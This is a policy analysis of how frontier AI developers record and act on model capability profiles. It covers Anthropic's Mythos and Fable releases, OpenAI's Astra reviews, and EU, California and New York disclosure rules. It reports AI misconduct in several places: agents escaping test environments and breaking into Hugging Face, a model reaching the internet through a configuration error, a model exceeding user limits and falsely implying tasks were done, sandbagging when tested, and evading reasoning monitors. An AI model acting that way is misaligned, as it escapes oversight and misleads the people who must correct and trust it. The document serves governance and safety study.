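An expectation needs its own entry in the profile, but the public knows very little about this one. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or give the size and timing of the expected speed-up. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish them. Outsiders can't check the forecast today, but they could later if Anthropic recorded it now, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file.

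### Checks that need only published documents

Some checks don't require inside access. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* compared the company's policy with the dates of its announcements. Under the version of the policy then in force, when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than its predecessors, it had to publish a discussion of how that model changed its risk analysis. It published the discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. But some launch partners, a group that included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had already been using the model for several weeks.

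The author concludes that Anthropic probably broke its rule, but the policy never defined "public deployment". The discussion was late if the phrase means any use outside the company, but Anthropic may have been on time if it means access for a wider group, such as the 40 or so additional organisations in the April announcement. The author sees no principled reason to count those organisations but not the launch partners, which is a fair objection to the second reading.

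A second rule gave Anthropic 30 days to publish such a discussion after determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the discussion appeared. But the 30 days started only when the company determined that the model posed such risks, and the policy set no deadline for deciding this. The author considers it unclear whether Anthropic broke this rule, and doubts that either lapse matters much for catastrophic risk except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist.

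A dated profile would help with such checks if the developer had to complete it before each wider release, including internal use. Reviewers could then compare the profile's date with the date each group got access.

AI models can do some of this checking. The August risk report includes a critique written by a model. Claude Opus also helped with the blog post about Mythos. It noticed the problem with the launch partners, which became the author's stronger complaint. But it also argued that Anthropic had probably broken the 30-day rule, partly because the company had analysed the new risks at such length. The author rejected that argument because a long analysis does not show that the risk is large.

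Models are good at comparing hundreds of pages for inconsistent wording, and anyone can check what they find by looking up the passages. Their approval is much less useful, because a developer's own model may reflect the assumptions of the people who trained it, and it can only criticise the evidence it receives.

#### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

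The results suggest that reviewers will often be unable to complete the first step of the procedure. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A reviewer cannot test a claim that risk is acceptable if the developer has not specified what would be unacceptable. Even the combined best practices scored only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75 per cent for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing.

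The study scored written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Several have also rewritten their frameworks since. A high score shows that outsiders would find it easier to predict and check a company's decisions, but not that the company has judged any particular model correctly.

### Redaction and dependence on the developer

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies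 how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

That is a real drawback, and a larger one for AI research than for most entries in a profile. But readers should at least know what is missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and a profile could do the same by marking a field "withheld" instead of leaving it out. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let elected officials examine it without giving it to competitors.

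The terms of a review matter as much as its length. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of the August report, relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. If a developer can veto reviews, however, the public may see only the favourable ones, and outsiders cannot tell how many were withheld.

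For its November assessment, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions but worked from Anthropic's records and interviews. It did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. METR does not accept payment for its work, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it access and computing credits. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence that it can, but a company that disliked such criticism could offer less access next time.

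Reviewers also cannot find problems that the developer has not noticed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons. When Anthropic disclosed this in August, it downgraded its February safety verdict. A reviewer who compared the February verdict with a capability profile would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake concerned the safeguards and not the model's abilities.

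### A profile that is consistent but wrong

Contradictions between documents can reveal an error only if the documents are based on different evidence. If a system card, a risk report and a safety case all copy the same profile entry, they will agree even when the entry is wrong. A shared profile prevents the confusion of November 2026 but makes such agreement more common.

Suppose that 15 per cent of a developer's "cannot" entries are wrong. If the reviewer's other documents all repeat those entries because they share a source, a search for contradictions will find none, and 15 per cent of the entries that pass will still be wrong. If the reviewer has independent evidence that would expose half of the errors, that share falls to about 8 per cent (0.075 ÷ 0.925).

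If a model can tell when it is being tested and holds back every time, it will look equally weak to the developer and to an outside evaluator, and both will underestimate it. Records of its ordinary work are more likely to expose the error.

A reviewer with only a few weeks should therefore pick the one or two "cannot" entries that the release depends on most and ask someone outside the company to try to refute them, using different tools and new tasks. The reviewer would usually learn more from this than from comparing every sentence in the developer's documents.

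## From the profile to the form of release

The same profile entries can justify different forms of release, so even a reviewer who accepts every entry cannot derive the release decision from the profile alone. Suppose a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. A developer might reasonably give it to security firms, or sell it to the public with filters that stop it from writing attacks, but refuse to publish its weights.

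The table below lists a proposed response to each kind of entry. No developer has adopted it, although several releases in 2026 roughly followed one of its rows.

| Profile entry | Release on the developer's own servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber ability; filters not yet proven | Selected partners only | No |
| High cyber ability; filters have held up in testing | General access with filters; fuller access for vetted users | No |
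| Low biological ability, confirmed with strong elicitation | General access without extra biology filters | Possible, if the ability stays low after fine-tuning |
| Unknown biological ability | More testing; until then, the same filters as for high ability | No |
| High ability, and the model ignores limits that users set | Delay | No |

A model usually falls into several rows at once. The last row also depends on how the model behaves, which a capability profile does not record.

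### How Anthropic decided on Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

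Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls this potentially the most important decision in the process, because a badly misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any customer had access. One day is a short time for such a check. Anthropic later described problematic actions by early internal versions and admitted that it found some faults in its safety processes only after staff were using the model.

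Tests then showed how good the model was at attacking software. Anthropic reasoned that this skill would help both defenders and attackers, and that broad access could speed up attacks. It therefore gave the model to a few organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This gave defenders a head start they would not have had if Anthropic had kept the model to itself.

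Anthropic's scaling policy had not required this restriction, as the company stated. The assessment that the policy did require gave no reason to hold the model back. It found that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone had access.

One explanation is that the policy was written for worse harms. It uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with regulations has a much lower threshold, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. A wave of cyberattacks could easily cost a billion dollars without threatening humanity. A threshold list can therefore cover the worst outcomes and still miss the ability that should decide a release.

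Mowshowitz finds it alarming that the policy did not catch the problem, especially since Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued the new version. He is somewhat reassured that the company restricted the model anyway, since he thinks such decisions depend more on whether a company can be trusted than on its rules.

But a rule at least lets outsiders show that a company broke it. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it could have truthfully said that its scaling policy allowed this. A published profile with an entry for cyber ability and a stated response to a high result would have made such a release much harder to defend.

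### One model released as Fable and Mythos

In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users. Both are the same underlying model, which the company expected users of Mythos Preview to find about as good or somewhat better. The difference since April was the safeguards, which Anthropic now judged robust enough for general release.

Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When they detect a dangerous request about cybersecurity, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Another classifier checks for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

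With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. But nobody tried to get around the classifiers in those tests, so the results show only that the classifiers cover the right subjects. In an outside bug bounty that tested their resistance to attack, participants spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the classifiers on almost any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do large-scale harm.

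Anthropic lifts the safeguards one domain at a time. Glasswing partners use the model without the cyber filters. For selected biology researchers, Anthropic planned a version that removes the biology and chemistry filters but keeps the cyber filters. A developer needs a capability profile with separate entries for each domain to make this kind of decision.

The filters also restrict legitimate users. They trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but a biologist without special access would get the weaker model for most professional questions. Anthropic accepted filters that were too broad so that it could release Fable sooner, and said it hoped to narrow them.

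### The cyber profile of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July, on cybersecurity tasks. It attributes the model's hacking skills to general improvement. The resulting profile is uneven, as these results, measured without safeguards, show.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
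| Targets on the same test for which it built a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. The lack of special training may explain part of the gap.

When the AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks, however, the model performed about as well as Mythos 5. It took over one network completely in 8 of 10 attempts, and on a better-defended one it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model. These networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an intruder may not have needed to write difficult new exploits. An entry that described Opus 5 simply as "weaker than Mythos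 5 at hacking" would therefore mislead anyone responsible for a poorly defended network.

Because Opus 5 sometimes came close to Mythos 5, Anthropic gave it nearly the same cyber filters as Fable. The one exception is that anyone may use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. The filters still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which computers can run but people cannot easily read.

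Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at the skill the exception covers, so weakness at that skill cannot justify the exception. Anthropic's stated reason is that programmers routinely look for bugs in their own source code, while people who search compiled programs are more often attackers. The profile supports the exception less directly. A user who finds a flaw with Opus 5 would get less help exploiting it than Mythos 5 would give, even if the filters on exploitation failed.

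This reasoning is weakest for open-source software, because attackers can read its code as easily as defenders can. An attacker could find a flaw with Opus 5 and write the exploit alone or with another model. The lighter filter may still be worthwhile if defenders use it more, but Anthropic would need evidence from actual use to show that.

### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

Anthropic's choices mostly concerned who would get a finished model. OpenAI also uses capability findings to decide how to train a model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before deployment.

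OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage. Reviewers consider the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI has begun to write safety cases as part of the process. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

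While a model is in training, OpenAI cannot be confident that it will behave well, so the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The isolation a model needs depends on its cyber ability. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing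 cost of the activity it covers.

These measures did not contain every model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

When OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can give it access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. Isolation then protects less, so OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour, system-level controls and real-time monitoring.

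**External deployment.** By September, OpenAI had decided to treat Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes its plan for a broad release with restrictions. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses to write attacks, and a group of testers was the first to get access for advanced security work. This is close to Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent would be worrying if OpenAI relied on refusals alone, but it also uses classifiers and investigates suspicious accounts.

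OpenAI had planned to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but decided against it in September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that it also obscured what it had done and could give the impression that it had completed tasks when it had not.

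OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, so a capability profile alone could not have justified the decision. But a model's abilities affect how much its bad behaviour matters. A weak model that ignores its instructions is mostly a nuisance, while a disobedient model that can break into other companies' systems could cause serious harm.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet" the company's bar. Neither news report defines that bar in measurable terms, which makes later decisions hard to compare. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. Readers cannot tell how severe that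 fault would have had to be for OpenAI to stop the release.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding GPT-6.1 back but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Publishing a profile would leave that decision with the company, but a regulator with the power to decide would need much the same information.

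### Whether safeguards make the exact level unimportant

Measuring exactly how dangerous a model would be without safeguards may seem pointless if the developer is going to apply strong ones anyway. Anthropic has made a version of this argument. In its April card, it wrote that once the necessary protections are in place, whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less load-bearing" for the overall risk assessment. In July it called the precise answer "less consequential" and said it might discuss the question in less detail.

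The argument has some force. Anthropic was not certain that Opus 5 could significantly help someone make a known biological weapon, but protected the model as if it could. A month of further tests might have settled the question without changing anything about the release. If the same staff had spent that month looking for holes in the filters, they would probably have reduced the risk more.

But this shows only that a yes-or-no finding can stop mattering. Two models over the same threshold can need very different protection. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and 1 per cent of them would succeed without it. With model A, 2 per cent of those who get past the filters succeed, and with model B, 20 per cent do.

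| Extra successful attacks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Filters stop 98% of attackers | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| No filters | 10 | 190 |

The filters would have to stop about 99.9 per cent of attackers to keep model B's extra attacks down to 0.2. If the developer recorded only that both models were over the threshold, it would have no reason to give B better filters. Even this comparison understates the risk from B, because attackers have more reason to keep trying when a model is more useful to them. Anthropic expected this with Fable, so it tested the model's safeguards against sustained attempts.

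Anthropic's decisions also show that differences in capability above a threshold matter. It already treated earlier models as able to help with known biological weapons, and it blocked a narrow set of dangerous questions. The threshold finding had not changed for Fable 5, but Anthropic extended the block to most of biology and chemistry. It was no longer certain that the narrow filter was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work.

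Some safeguards also depend on what models can do. Fable's filters are useful only if Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked questions, is safe enough to do so. Monitoring works only if the model cannot hide what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests where they were instructed to try. A developer can therefore use an entry on covert abilities to judge how far it can rely on monitoring.

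Finally, a developer that skips the measurement may need it later. A rough finding is enough to justify strict filters, but loosening them requires more detail. Anthropic, for example, wants to narrow Fable's biology filters, and to do that safely it has to know which kinds of biology the model could dangerously help with.

### Why open weights leave so little to fall back on

When a safeguard fails on a hosted model, the developer can repair the filter, ban the account or withdraw the model. Anthropic once suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. A developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. The classifiers remain on the developer's servers, and the developer has no record of what people ask the model.

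In the example above, an open release puts both models in the bottom row of the table. Model B would add 190 successful attacks instead of 3.8, and no fix by the developer could reduce that number. Some obstacles would remain, such as the cost of the computers needed to run a large model, but the developer does not control them and they tend to shrink as hardware improves.

The safety argument for open weights therefore rests almost entirely on entries that record the absence of an ability. Those entries have to remain true after fine-tuning and when the model is used with tools that nobody has built yet. For a hosted model, 85 per cent confidence in such an entry might be acceptable, because the developer could add filters if it turned out to be wrong. The same confidence would be much too low for an open release if the ability could cause mass casualties. The developer of a hosted model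 can also use these entries to judge how well it needs to protect the weights from theft.

### When to rewrite the profile after release

A profile describes what a model could do under certain test conditions, but users may soon go beyond those conditions. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) noted that people had already drawn new abilities out of released models with better prompts, supporting software, unexpected uses and combinations with other systems. METR lists evaluations after deployment among the common elements of company safety policies.

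A developer should rewrite an entry when its test conditions no longer cover what a realistic attacker could do, or when someone produces the observation that would refute it. Four kinds of change are likely to make a rewrite necessary.

**New tools.** If a developer connects a model to a web browser or a laboratory robot, a profile entry based on tests without that tool is out of date. Even a trivial addition can matter. On one test of building exploits, Anthropic used software that prompted Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This raised the model's average from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 steps, a small gain that any user could get.

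More computing can make the same model more capable. The AI Security Institute gave Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks, and still expected a higher limit to improve the results. Price cuts have a similar effect. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview. If a developer halved an existing model's price, an attacker with $5,000 could buy twice as many tokens, and a profile entry based on tests at the old price would understate the danger.

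**Fine-tuning.** After training a model further, the developer should at least check the profile entries most likely to have changed. If the developer starts letting customers fine-tune the model, it should repeat any test designed on the assumption that they could not.

A user may publish a method that gets the model to do what its profile says it cannot. The developer should then try the method on fresh tasks and count the successes. Neilon describes a proposal in which companies decide in advance what will trigger an investigation, such as unusual patterns of use or outside reports of misuse. The observations that a profile lists as refuting its claims could be some of these triggers.

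OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the company to reassess a model's risks after deployment, using its monitoring and any investigations of serious incidents. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reconsiders at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Six months is too long to wait after a specific warning. If users show in the second week after release that a model can write working exploits, the developer should correct the profile entry and tighten the filters immediately.

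Once a model's weights are public, correcting an entry in its profile cannot change who has access. Software companies and public health agencies can still use the correction to learn what to prepare for, and it can give the developer a reason not to publish the next model's weights.

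## What the law requires developers to write down

No law requires a capability profile. The closest legal equivalent is a report that the European Union expects from developers of the most capable models, and most of it goes to a regulator, not to the public. California requires a shorter public report at release, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027.

### The EU's Model Report

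The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs commits to writing a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts such a model on the EU market.

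The report has to describe in general terms what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how it differs from the company's other models. It must also cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories therefore have to assess persuasion even if their own policies leave it out. To help identify risks, the Code lists 14 capabilities to consider, such as long-term planning, using tools and knowing when a test is under way, but it does not require an entry for each.

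The Code is much more specific about evidence. Signatories must report every evaluation result that helps explain the risks, along with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with human scores. The elicitation must match what the attackers in the relevant scenario could manage. The report must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model to the risk with safeguards in place.

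For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. Random selection stops the company from choosing flattering examples, but five samples will often miss less common faults. A broken tool that spoils half of the attempts has a 97 per cent chance of showing up in at least one of the five samples, while one that spoils a tenth has only a 41 per cent chance. The regulator can ask for more samples.

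The company must then justify its decision to proceed by explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and how much safety margin it allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. AI Lab Watch complained that developers' public reports lacked this kind of information. The Code requires this information, but only in the version for the regulator.

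That regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The company sends it the report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The test results can arrive three weeks after the public gets the model. The Code does not require companies to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

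Signatories must update the report when something seriously undermines their justification, such as new tools or a larger computing budget for each task. For their most capable models, they generally have to update it every six months anyway.

A company can skip some of these steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and no other known difference may make it materially more dangerous. Like any relative assessment, this relies on the earlier judgement. Under the Code, if the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

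### Who is bound, and what the EU can enforce

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the Model Report. Meta did not sign, but it has the same legal duties for any model the Act covers. Companies may show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), so Meta could meet those duties without writing a Model Report in this form.

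The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

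The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

In early November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This also limits Model Reports, because a company can only report what it has noticed.

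*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from that month in which campaigners raised a related problem. The most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, so the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. That would require staff, and when enforcement began, the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts.

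### California and New York

California's law, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

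Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

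The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker closely supervises the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if the attack would have been impossible without the model. Manipulation is not listed either, so a developer could comply fully without publishing anything about a model's ability to manipulate people or to help a hacker who supervises it.

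The definition also sets a baseline for uplift by excluding information that people could get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot already gives the same answers.

SB 53 is clearer about when the report is due than Anthropic's old policy, which never defined "public deployment". The California law counts any release to a third party as deployment, unless the release is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Early access for companies that use a model to secure their own software would probably count.

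Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act was originally designed separately from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the Act with California's law. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, gives the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds that the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

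From January, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

The two laws may still diverge. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The office might be able to ask for more specific statements about capabilities without a new law.

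### How the laws compare with a profile entry

The table compares the legal requirements with the seven fields of a profile entry, and adds a row for anything a developer must decide before testing. It uses California's wording because New York's amendments largely follow it. "Optional" means a developer may, but need not, include the information.

| Field | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
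|---|---|---|
| Claim | Required, but only as a general description of capabilities | Optional; the required summary concerns risk |
| Level | Required as test scores, not as a success rate for each claim | Optional beyond a summary of results |
| Test conditions | Required, including elicitation | Optional |
| Evidence | Required: all relevant results, with random samples | Summary required; detail optional |
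| Confidence | Partly required: safety margins and uncertainties about how people will use the model | Optional |
| Refuting observation | Partly required: conditions that would undermine the case for release | Optional |
| Date and model version | Required | Release date required; tested version optional |
| Fixed before testing | Nothing, though measurable risk tiers must be in place two weeks before release | Nothing; the developer must publish how it defines and assesses thresholds |

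An EU Model Report could supply most of a profile, although someone would still have to turn its scores into claims. A California report could contain much less and still comply with the law.

Neither text requires pre-specification. The Code comes closest, because signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches the example tier for cyberattacks if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. But a developer that finished testing three weeks before release could then choose its tiers and still meet the two-week deadline.

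The Code also calls for companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The AI Office could later compare this forecast with what happened. But a company can forecast that it will cross a tier in 2027 without predicting how a particular model will score.

California law lets a large developer change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This provision does not stop the developer from releasing a model in the meantime, so someone reading the transparency report on release day might apply a threshold that the developer had already dropped.

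### The federal proposals

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further than the state laws, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three proposals described as requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government have a model evaluated and block it if it is dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would depend less on what developers chose to write down.

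A regulator that approves releases has to decide what an applicant must demonstrate. A capability profile could provide the factual part of an application.

### How much of a profile to publish

A detailed profile could help attackers. Suppose an entry states that a model can break into one type of industrial controller in 60 per cent of attempts but into other types in only 5 per cent. Attackers would learn to target the first type. Factories that use it would also learn that they need to protect it, but they might take months to replace it.

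An entry's claim and level are usually safe to publish if they are general enough, such as a claim that the model can break into "some common industrial equipment". The test conditions and evidence are more sensitive, because they may include the prompts and tools that got the best performance out of the model. A competitor, or an attacker with access to the same model, could copy those methods. But outsiders need the same details to repeat a test and refute the entry.

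A public summary reaches people a regulator may never contact, such as software companies that need to prepare for new attacks. It also puts the developer's claims on record. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But a summary may be too vague to check. The EU Code requires one only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets companies remove sensitive commercial information.

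Developers can be more candid in a confidential full version, as Anthropic was in its August risk report. A regulator that receives full versions from several companies can also compare their methods and notice when one tests less thoroughly. But the public has to trust the regulator to read the reports carefully, and a collection of detailed entries on dangerous abilities would attract spies.

An outside reviewer can read both versions and report publicly whether they agree, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. The EU Code requires outside evaluations unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company, and they keep control over publishing their findings.

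The American laws rely much less on outsiders. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. New York's final law also omits third-party audits. A developer in California must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to involve any.

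These options work better together. A developer could publish the claim, level, confidence, refuting observation and date of each entry, and give the regulator the test conditions and evidence. An outside reviewer with access to everything could then repeat the most important tests and confirm that the public entries match the full ones. If even the claim is too dangerous to publish, the developer can mark it "withheld" and give the reason. Similarly, California already requires a developer that redacts its report to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the original for five years.
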